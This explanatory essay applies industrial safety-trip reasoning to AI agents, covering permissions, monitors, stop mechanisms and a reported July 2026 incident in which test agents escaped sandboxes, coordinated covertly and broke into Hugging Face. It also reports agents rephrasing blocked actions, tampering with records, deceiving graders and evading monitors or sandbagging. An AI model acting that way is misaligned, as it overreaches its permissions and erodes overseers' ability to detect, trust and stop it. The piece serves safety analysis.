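Some dangers are hard to detect without AI. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built a prototype that stops a robot when a person comes too close. A language model helped to turn a machinery safety standard into a rule during design, and engineers were to verify the result. When the robot is working, a neural network finds people in camera images, and a fixed rule compares their distance with

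maximum approach speed × reaction time + 1.5 × braking distance.

If a person and the robot can approach each other at 2 m per second, the system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot needs 0.2 m to brake, the system has to trigger a stop when the person is 0.7 m away. This rule is as simple as the one for the petrol tank, but its input comes from a neural network, so the AI is part of the safety function and the advantages of level D no longer apply. Two computers run the system in parallel, which protects against a hardware fault in one of them, but if both use the same network, they will probably overlook the same person. A conventional laser scanner could detect that person without having to recognise them as a person, though it would also stop the robot for approaches that a camera system might recognise as harmless.

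## Whether an AI agent's dangerous actions can be detected and stopped

The trip on the petrol tank works no matter what controls the inlet valve, so a company can use a controller that it cannot prove safe. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent, a general-purpose AI model that works on tasks by using software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent might pay invoices, repair a company's programs or write to its customers. If a separate system can stop the agent's harmful actions, the company can use the agent without proving that it always behaves well.

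In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) point out that safety engineers regard human error as unavoidable but manageable, and design the surrounding system so that one person's mistake does less damage. The paper proposes doing the same for AI agents, alongside better training of the models.

For a separate system to do this job, four premises have to hold:

1. People can name the hazards in advance.
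2. A measurable quantity signals each hazard.
3. Something can stop the action in time.
4. Stopping leaves a safe state.

The petrol tank meets all four premises. Four imaginary examples show how far the premises hold for AI agents. A payment agent pays a company's suppliers, and the bank refuses any payment that would take the month's total above a cap. A coding agent maintains a company's software and can delete its production database, the live records the business runs on. An internet agent does research with unrestricted internet access. A sales agent writes to customers and can persuade or deceive them.

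### Naming the hazards

The vessels, pipes and materials in a plant are fixed, so engineers can go through them one by one in a hazard study. They don't have to foresee every cause of a dangerous condition, because a trip responds to the condition it measures, whatever caused it.

A company can take the same shortcut with an agent by listing hazards instead of their causes. It cannot list every reason why the coding agent might delete the database, but it can list the loss of the records as a single hazard. Paying the wrong people and sending customers' data to outsiders are two others.

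An agent's dangerous actions are hard to detect and stop because agents can do so many things. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent's possible failures are open-ended and that no one can list them at the design stage. If an agent has 20 commands, an analyst can study each one, but there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five. A command may also do something its name does not suggest. Bellay and colleagues give the example of an interface labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon.

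Giving an agent fewer tools shortens the list of its hazards. The payment agent can only submit payments, so nearly all the direct harm it can do is to pay too much or pay the wrong account. The internet agent can open accounts, hire people and run programs on rented computers, so a list of its hazards would include nearly everything a person can do online.

Safety reviews at plants also miss hazards. Reviewers at Texas City dismissed the risk of the overfill that later killed 15 people. But they could study the tower, and a better review could have found the danger. It is much less clear that any review could find the dangers of the internet agent.

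### Measuring the danger

Some of the harm an agent can do is as easy to measure as the level in a tank. A bank can add up payments, and a database can count deleted records. Software can also check each proposed action against written rules. According to Bensalem and colleagues, one such system, AgentSpec, prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of tests on coding agents. If real attempts resembled the tests, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be less than 0.1, but the example tank needed a PFD of 0.01.

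Other harm can be detected only by looking at several actions together. Bellay and colleagues describe "mosaic" actions, which are harmless individually but harmful in combination. For instance, a cyber-attack can consist of tasks that each look like routine maintenance. The danger in a piece of text can also depend on facts outside it. If the sales agent writes that a fund has not lost money in ten years, a reader would need to know the fund's record to tell whether the claim is fraudulent.

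One answer is to measure the accumulated result instead of judging each step. A cap on total monthly payments blocks a £50,000 loss whether the agent tries to make one payment or 100 payments of £500. This works where the harm depends on the amount. A limit on the volume of data leaving the company would stop the internet agent from copying out a customer database, but not from sending someone a 20-character password.

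Where there is no such quantity, the company needs a monitor that can judge what an action means, which in practice is a person or a second AI model. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

harmful actions flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9

harmless actions flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000.

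More than 99% of the alarms are false. If checking each alarm takes five minutes, the company needs 84 hours of staff time a day. It would probably set the monitor to flag fewer actions, which would cause it to miss more of the dangerous ones.

Disguised requests are even harder to detect. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which language models without a dedicated monitor missed 12% of requests outside their permitted subject. When the testers disguised the requests, the models missed 71%. A level sensor in a petrol tank does not have this weakness, because wording cannot change the level it measures.

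### Stopping in time

The tank's trip had half an hour. An agent can do its damage much faster, though speed alone does not rule out a trip. Suppose the company's database holds 10 million records, the agent deletes 100,000 a second, and a trip cuts off its access once 10,000 have gone. If the cut-off takes half a second, the loss is

10,000 + 100,000 × 0.5 = 60,000 records,

or 0.6% of the database, which the company can restore from a backup. But a single command can also delete everything at once. There is then no interval between the trip point and the total loss, and a safeguard has to act before the command runs.

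Many of an agent's actions happen all at once, and nobody can undo them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible actions and errors that accumulate from step to step among the problems that arise when a model acts instead of only answering.

When there is too little time to stop an action, designers can often add a delay. A database can hide deleted records for a week before erasing them, and a bank can hold the first payment to a new supplier overnight. The delay gives time to intervene, as the empty space above the tank's trip point does. It also has a drawback, because the database needs extra storage and the supplier is paid late. The sales agent's messages could also wait in a queue, but this helps only if someone can recognise the deceptive ones.

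A blocked agent may simply try again. Bellay and colleagues note that an agent may reject an action because a policy forbids it, then rephrase essentially the same action until it gets past the policy. Suppose a monitor misses each version with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The tank's trip avoids this problem because the valve stays shut until someone resets it. A company could similarly suspend an agent after its first blocked action, which would keep the chance at 0.1. This would not work with a monitor that raises 1,000 false alarms a day, because the agent would hardly ever run. Suspension suits rules that rarely raise false alarms, such as a cap on payments.

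### What the stop leaves behind

Agents seem easier to stop safely than reactors, because a reactor can keep heating after its feed stops, while a program that is not running does nothing. Stopping an agent can still cause problems if it leaves a task unfinished or if people were relying on it.

If the trip stops the coding agent halfway through moving records from an old database to a new one, the old database may be switched off while the new one is incomplete. Databases prevent this problem on a small scale with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Longer tasks need a recovery procedure that people have written and tested beforehand, such as a script that restores the last working version. The company can't leave the recovery to the agent, because the agent's misbehaviour may have caused the trip.

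Services that depend on the agent are harder to protect. If the payment agent stops, suppliers get their money late. Stopping an agent that dispatches ambulances could lead to deaths. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of a car approaching an obstacle at high speed, where the agent's refusal to steer can cause the crash.

In such cases the safe state has to include another way to do the work. Operators at the Yokkaichi distillation column could return to conventional control at any time. An ambulance service that had replaced its dispatchers with an agent would have no such fallback, and fewer people would have the dispatchers' skills with each year that the agent performed well.

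An agent that can run programs might also have started others, including copies of itself, on other computers, and these would keep running after the original was shut down. On the tank, closing one valve on the inlet pipe stops the petrol however many pumps there are upstream. Similarly, freezing the payment agent's account stops payments by every program that uses it. But the internet agent's copies might have their own accounts on computers that the company does not control, and the company would then have no single point at which to stop them all.

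### Permissions are not trips

The simplest way to protect the production database is to limit the coding agent's permissions by withholding the database's credentials, such as its password or digital key. Limits of this kind work differently from shutdown systems, although people sometimes describe them that way. A shutdown system, or trip, has to detect a dangerous condition and then act, whereas withholding a credential involves no detection and has no response time. It is more like keeping a smaller stock of petrol, the inherently safer approach.

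The difference matters when something fails. Suppose one company gives its payment agent a prepaid card holding £2,000, and another gives its agent an account holding £500,000 with a spending cap of £2,000. While everything works, neither agent can spend more than £2,000. If the bank's software fails to apply the cap, the second agent can spend the full £500,000, while the first is still limited to the £2,000 on its card.

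Permissions can fail if someone leaves a password in a file the agent can read, or if two permissions that are harmless separately allow something harmful together. They also limit useful work, since a coding agent that can't reach the production database can't repair it. Staff may then grant wider access to get the work done, much as plant staff bypass a trip that keeps stopping deliveries. A company can reduce this pressure by granting access for one task at a time and letting it expire.

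According to the argument for separation, a company can give an agent wide powers without trusting it. If an agent does no harm because it has few powers, that is evidence for restricting agents, but little evidence for relying on a trip when an agent could do a great deal of damage.

### The four agents compared

| Agent | Hazards named in advance | Measurable signal | Stopped in time | Safe state |
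|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent, cap held by the bank | Yes for overspending; wrong payees need a separate rule | Yes, the running total | Yes, the bank refuses before the money leaves | Usually, though bills may go unpaid |
| Coding agent able to delete the database | Yes for lost records; less so for subtle damage | Yes for mass deletion, no for slow corruption | Only if deletion is delayed or needs approval | Yes, with a tested backup |
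| Internet agent | No | For a few hazards | Sometimes | Not if copies or other programs run elsewhere |
| Sales agent that persuades or deceives | Only in broad terms | Not reliably | Only before the message goes out | The writing stops, but readers keep their false beliefs |

The payment agent is most like the petrol tank, because the bank enforces the cap on its own computers and doesn't need to understand why the agent is paying. But a £50,000 cap would not stop a £40,000 payment to a fraudster.

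Whether a safety system could detect and stop the coding agent depends on the kind of damage the agent does. A trip that counts deletions would miss an agent that changed one price in every thousand. By the time anyone noticed, the backups might contain the wrong prices too.

With the sales agent, it may work better to check what the customer does next. If the agent persuades a customer to transfer her savings, her bank could delay the unusually large payment and telephone her. The bank would be checking an amount of money, which is easier than checking whether the agent was honest. This would not help where the harm is a changed vote or a broken friendship, because no institution is in a position to delay those actions.

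The argument for separation therefore holds for particular harms and not for an agent as a whole. A perfect safeguard against deletion would not stop the coding agent from leaking the same records. Plants also need a separate safety function for each hazard, but a tank has few hazards and rarely gains new ones, while an agent gains more each time someone gives it a new tool.

### Three separately certified layers

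Bensalem and colleagues propose an architecture meant to cover agents more completely, though their position paper does not report a finished system. They mainly argue that a single check cannot make an agent safe, because the information needed to judge safety arrives at different times.

They illustrate this with a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if residents need it, and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model turns the request into a plan, which passes through three layers:

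1. The user layer checks the plan against the request, the rules and the caregiver's authority before the robot looks at its surroundings. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
2. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones for which the robot is certified. If a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, it blocks that visit.
3. The functional layer supervises the movements themselves, using methods such as the barrier functions that filter an AI controller's commands. It halts the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

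Each layer has a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee that holds with some probability. The user layer assumes that an authorised person made the request. Its guarantee, a permissible plan, is the operational layer's assumption, and so on down the chain. Using illustrative figures based loosely on published tests, Bensalem and colleagues multiply the probability that each layer's guarantee holds, given that the earlier ones did:

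0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857.

This calculation resembles layers of protection analysis (LOPA), except that every layer has to succeed. The tank needs only one working layer because its layers back each other up. The robot's layers deal with different dangers, so a better user layer cannot prevent a collision. If the chance that every layer succeeds is 0.857, about one run in seven would break a guarantee. A robot that made seven runs a day would average one breach daily, though not every breach would injure someone.

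Dependence between layers also has a different effect. Ignoring any benefit from earlier checks, the layers' individual success rates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The worst case is that their failures never coincide, so that each spoils a different run:

1 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.77.

Bensalem and colleagues use this result, 0.77, as a lower bound because it doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. If the failures coincided as much as possible, the result would be 0.90, the rate of the weakest layer. The true rate must be between 0.77 and 0.90, a much narrower range than common causes produced for the tank. This is a strength of the method, provided someone knows the individual rates.

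The paper's other figures are less reliable. It presents 0.830 as a tighter lower bound, after adding the rates at which pairs of layers fail together. But 0.830 is an upper bound, because the calculation omits a correction for all three layers failing at once. The paper's exact formula gives 0.826 for the same inputs. This differs from 0.857, which the paper also presents as exact, because the figures behind 0.857 imply that the first two layers fail together in 4.3% of runs, while the other calculation assumes 2%. These errors don't invalidate the architecture, but they show how easily such a certificate could be wrong.

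Estimating the rates is the harder problem. Engineers can treat valve tests as repeated independent trials, but they cannot treat an agent's steps that way because each step depends on earlier ones. A new version of the language model would also require new estimates. For now, Bensalem and colleagues call their formulas a "certification target rather than deployable certificates". Their framework would count a layer that blocked every action as perfectly safe, and it covers only single agents.

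The paper also offers a proof that at least three layers are needed. The proof shows that a check made before the robot looks around can't establish that the corridor is clear. It is weaker as a claim about design, because any single component that did all three checks would count as three layers with hidden boundaries. It also doesn't show that three layers are enough. The functional layer deals with force, speed and collisions, and its equivalent for the sales agent is not obvious.

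### Guardrails that predict and correct

Pandya and colleagues study agents for which refusing to act is unsafe. Their guardrail, ReGuard, predicts whether an action will lead to harm later and, if so, replaces it with a safer one. The design resembles the Simplex arrangement for a reactor, but a small language model learns to act as both the monitor and the fallback, using a written description of the situation.

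Designers first define a margin, which is positive while things are safe and negative after a failure. For any situation, they then define

V = the smallest margin the agent will reach if it does its best to stay safe from now on.

V is negative when the agent can no longer avoid failure, and zero or more otherwise. ReGuard learns to estimate V by trial and error in a simulator, and intervenes when an action would make V negative.

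One of the shopping tests shows why prediction matters. The cart held seven items totaling $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove five items before checkout. An unprotected agent first removed the items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. It could then remove only two of the remaining four, which cost $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99. Removing the two most expensive would have left $50.99, so the agent could no longer meet the budget, although every removal had lowered the total. It checked out at $118.98. With ReGuard, the total was $40.94.

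ReGuard kept within the budget on seven of eight carts. So did GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI that had no special training for the task, while three small models managed four or five. With so few carts, a system that succeeds on seven could have a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. A bank that refused any payment above $50 would have prevented overspending on all eight. That cap would protect the money better, but it would sometimes have left the shopper with nothing, so the guardrail is more useful for getting the shopping done.

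In a driving test, a simulated car had to steer past obstacles at a constant speed:

| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail given the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Guardrail trained to judge one action at a time | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Even the guardrail with exact information failed in 13.2% of runs, so some of ReGuard's failures may have been unavoidable. ReGuard's monitor also overestimated how often its fallback would recover, and identified only 56% of the actions from which the fallback would not have recovered. A trip that missed 44% of demands would reduce risk by a factor of little more than two, well below SIL 1. The comparison is loose because ReGuard checks every step and may catch a later action after missing an earlier one.

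Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that could only stop the agent. It had the lowest failure rate, but the simulation ended whenever the guardrail stopped the agent, whereas a real car would have kept moving. In another test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by a language model. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, but when the driver followed only advice that seemed urgent, it fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. Because this kind of safeguard depends on the driver following its advice, it is much weaker than a plant safety system that closes a valve itself.

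ReGuard mainly helps with stopping in time and finding a safe state. It still needs people to define failure in advance and a simulator that reliably shows which actions end badly. Such simulators exist for steering and shopping carts, but not for most of what the internet agent might do. Al-Refai and colleagues find a related gap in power systems, vehicles and robots, large-scale computing, and communication networks, where engineers have done little to combine mathematical proofs about an agent with checks on it while it runs.

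### The stop button in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing an AI system it classes as high-risk be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to monitor the system for anomalies and override its output. All these requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

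The stop button described in Article 14 is like a plant's emergency stop button rather than its automatic trip, because a person has to notice the danger and decide to act. Nobody could press it in time to stop a command that deletes a database in a second. A company can add automatic safeguards, but Article 14 does not specify a measured limit that triggers a stop. It also does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what that means for half-finished tasks and for services that cannot simply stop.

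The requirement is not yet in force. Under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has a separate timetable. The amending regulation, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but it lets the Commission limit the requirement for AI in some regulated products where other EU law already protects people equally well.

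Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on what it is for, and less on how much damage it could do. A coding agent that could delete an online shop's entire database would probably fall outside the listed uses, so the shop would have to decide whether to install a stop button.

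## Whether a safeguard can be independent of an AI agent

The bank's cap on the payment agent is independent of the agent, but a safeguard inside the company may not be. An agent and its safeguard can fail together if they run on the same computers, if both come from similar AI models, if the agent learns to get around the safeguard, or if the company switches the safeguard off. A July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, involved all of these causes except similar models.

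### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep a program away from the internet and from OpenAI's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

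For these tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also ran without the usual instructions to stay within bounds and without the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on the tests.

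That left the sandbox as the main barrier. Agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access from inside it to a service that stored software packages and could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and got out of the sandbox through it. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

The company had several warnings:

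| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to a test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that the package service had been taken over | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
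| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated, began stopping the tests and made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On 8 July, one day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet by a new route. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI now says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Staff dealt with the immediate fault but did not find out why the problem kept recurring, as happened with the gauge that stuck 14 times at Buncefield.

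### Computers that the agent can reach

The sandbox and the limits on internet access were not independent barriers, because both depended on the package service. By 19 July agents had also gained full control of a research cluster that supported the sandboxes, so they could have reached any monitor running on it. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to alter records of their actions, but none of the attempts it observed changed the activity logs that its monitors use.

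As in a plant, the remedy is to put the safeguard on equipment that the agent's commands cannot change. OpenAI now requires risky workloads to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it is adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that it trains its most advanced models with no live internet access. This last change reduces the hazard itself, much as storing less petrol would, rather than improving the safeguard.

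OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a trip is Control Room, which it announced on 9 November 2026. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training run or a test, Control Room gives it an identification number.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
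3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses, and the model produces nothing more for it.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly change the code of their own jobs. Plants keep the trip's logic out of the control system for the same reason. Control Room also works like a valve that closes when it loses power. If the service fails, the engines reject every request, so a fault stops research rather than leaving it unprotected. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models and OpenAI would extend it to the rest within days.

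A stop can take up to 35 seconds, because the engines store recent permissions to save time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. In 35 seconds, the coding agent that deletes 100,000 records a second would delete 3.5 million, about a third of the example database. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's own programs may keep running after the model stops, so a deletion script the agent had already started might still finish. Control Room also cannot stop a model running outside these engines. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models that bypass the system.

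There is little evidence about how well Control Room works. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs the system has stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

At least once, a separate safety layer has worked after another failed. In September, a model in training used a gap left by a wrong network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, by contrast, no such monitor was running.

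### When the agent and the monitor make the same mistake

A monitor on a separate computer can still share the agent's misunderstandings. Suppose the coding agent believes that a clean-up command deletes only temporary files, because it learned this from an out-of-date manual. A monitor that learned from the same manual would approve the command.

OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on AI models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes quick detectors that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer that reads the model's reasoning and actions, and an AI investigator that examines whatever the reviewer flags. People see a case only after the AI investigator has examined it.

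Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one called Helm and the other run by Hugging Face. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
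|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Buying the monitor from a different company helped surprisingly little. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than other pairs did, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Sharing a basic design added about 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Two models of average accuracy with different makers and designs still agreed on their errors about 40% of the time on that leaderboard, three times the rate expected by chance.

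On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A company that used one to check the other would have had almost no diversity, even though the models came from different suppliers.

More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for maker and design. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency with a different measure. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. If the rest is real, better models will make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common, much as capable programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

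These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often a monitor misses a harmful action, and choosing an exam answer is different from recognising damage. But shared mistakes can still affect monitoring. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers, and a grader that had made the same mistake marked the wrong answer as correct. Suppose a monitor would itself get half of the agent's mistaken cases wrong, and would make the same mistake as the agent in 60% of those. It would then approve 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the agent's errors.

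The following example uses that 30%. All its figures are illustrative. An agent makes 100 harmful attempts a year, and a monitor misses 1% of them, independently of whatever made the agent go wrong:

100 × 0.01 = 1 gets through.

Now suppose that in 30 of the 100 cases the monitor shares the agent's blind spot and approves the action. It still misses 1% of the others:

30 + 70 × 0.01 = 30.7, or about 31 get through.

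A second monitor of the same kind, with the same blind spot, improves only the second term:

30 + 70 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 30 get through.

The first monitor has a nominal PFD of 0.01 but a PFD of 0.31 in use, so it reduces the risk by a factor of little more than three, well short of SIL 1. Adding a different kind of check that misses 10% of all cases, for unrelated reasons, would leave about three missed cases in 100. A mediocre safeguard with its own weaknesses is therefore much more useful here than a second excellent one with the same weakness as the first.

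The most independent checks don't need a model's judgement, such as the bank's cap or a rule that counts deletions. Where no limit or count would work, a monitor can gather its own evidence. OpenAI's AI investigator can write and run code in an isolated computer to test what happened. Running the clean-up command on a copy of the files would expose the mistake in the manual. People can also check an agent's work, and their errors probably differ more from the agent's than another model's would, but they cannot read everything an agent does.

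OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its first detectors clear. If the detectors wrongly cleared 100 harmful episodes, the reviewer would see about five, and OpenAI would learn that the detectors had a gap unless the reviewer had the same one. Activity from the most advanced training runs and from OpenAI's internal coding agents skips these detectors and goes straight to the reviewer.

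### How many tests a monitor needs

A company could measure a monitor's PFD directly by staging harmful attempts and counting how many it misses. If the true PFD is p, the chance that the monitor catches all of n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is below p, the company needs enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| PFD to show | Trials needed without a miss |
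|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 29 |
| below 0.01 | 299 |
| below 0.001 | 2,995 |

One miss raises the requirement. Showing a PFD below 0.01 takes 473 trials if the monitor fails in one of them.

Monitors are easier to test than the tank's trip, which is needed only about once a century. A computer could run 2,995 staged attempts in a day, so an AI company has little excuse for not knowing how its monitor performs on such a test.

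The strength of this result depends on how much the attempts differ from one another. Suppose the 2,995 trials consist of 30 different schemes, each reworded about 100 times, and the monitor detects either every version of a scheme or none. The company has then in effect run 30 trials, which supports a PFD below about 0.1. The company also has to restart the count when it replaces the agent or the monitor with a new version.

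Trials also have to resemble what the agent will do in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods. OpenAI released it to a limited group of employees, and it failed in ways that the tests before this internal release had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from those failures.

The July agents show where such gaps can occur. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the discussion. A trial of short, solvable tasks would have contained little of this behaviour, and the monitor could have passed it without being tested on the kind of demand that mattered.

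OpenAI later replayed the recorded July activity with its new monitoring in place. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is only one easy trial. OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and tuned monitors to recognise such behaviour, and the recorded agents could not respond to the new monitor.

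### An agent that adapts to the safeguard

Unlike a valve, an agent might change its behaviour because someone is testing it. It can also search for a gap, as an intruder in a plant does. Suppose a monitor catches everything except one kind of action, which makes up one in 1,000 of the staged attempts. The monitor has a 74% chance of passing 299 random trials. If the agent discovers that kind of action and uses it every time, the monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) in use is 1.

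An agent can discover the gap during a task by trying one route after another, as the July agents did after OpenAI closed their first ones. It can also discover the gap during training. If a company rewards an agent for finishing a task and penalises it when the monitor raises an alarm, the agent can improve its score either by behaving well or by avoiding detection, and the company cannot tell which from the score alone. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that they did so more often over a training run.

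Some of the July agents tried to deceive the grading program, which they believed decided their score, for example by erasing parts of their own records. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and the agents wrote openly about the deception in their chains of thought. This suggests that a monitor that reads the chain of thought is most reliable when nothing in training rewards the agent for hiding its reasoning.

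Monitoring may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, says Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of control over its reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

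OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. It found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The number of flags is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose Sol had misbehaved seriously 100 times and the monitor had caught 90 of them. If the monitor then flagged Astra 45 times, Astra could have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 90%, or 90 times with the monitor catching only half. OpenAI's other tests of Astra's behaviour favour the first explanation, but a company that measures behaviour with a monitor needs separate evidence that the monitor hasn't become worse.

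Astra's design is part of the concern. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which pass a model's internal results through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more of its work without written reasoning. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping the chain of thought monitorable.

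Companies can reduce this dependence by having the monitor rely on the agent's actions, because an agent that moves money has to send a payment instruction whatever it writes in its reasoning. They can also keep the monitor's alarms out of the training score, though they then lose a way to teach the agent to behave better. A third option is to have another model search for the gaps first. OpenAI says that teams of its strongest models continually try to escape its training environment. This kind of search is limited by the abilities of the models that carry it out, so it offers the least assurance about a new agent more capable than any of them.

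### An alarm to staff or an automatic stop

In August 2026 OpenAI's new response to concerning activity was an alarm. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting such activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

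This is stricter than an ordinary plant alarm, because doubt is treated as a reason to stop. On 27 June, by contrast, staff looked at the evidence and let the test continue. But the arrangement still depends on people answering the page and following the rule, and an hour could pass before anything stops. That would have been soon enough in July, when more than 30 hours passed between the escape and the break-in, but it would be too slow for an agent that deletes a database in 100 seconds.

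OpenAI wrote in August that fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems was its "end goal", and a letter to members of Congress on 2 September described the same aim, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. By November, Control Room had made an automatic stop technically possible. In an announcement quoted in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), the company promises a halt "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene", a phrase that doesn't specify who or what decides. Raj and The Insider both report that a monitor can send the order itself. Neither explains which alarms lead to a stop without a person, so it remains unclear how much of the system works as an automatic trip and how much as an alarm that a person must act on.

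OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Like false trips in a plant, this cost gives a company an ongoing reason to monitor less.

### A company that can switch the safeguard off

OpenAI had a sound reason to disable its filters in July, since a test of maximum ability would mean little with them on. But a plant that keeps running with a faulty trip has to make up for the lost protection, and OpenAI had no equivalent. In a test it built afterwards, the ordinary product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that those missing layers mattered a great deal.

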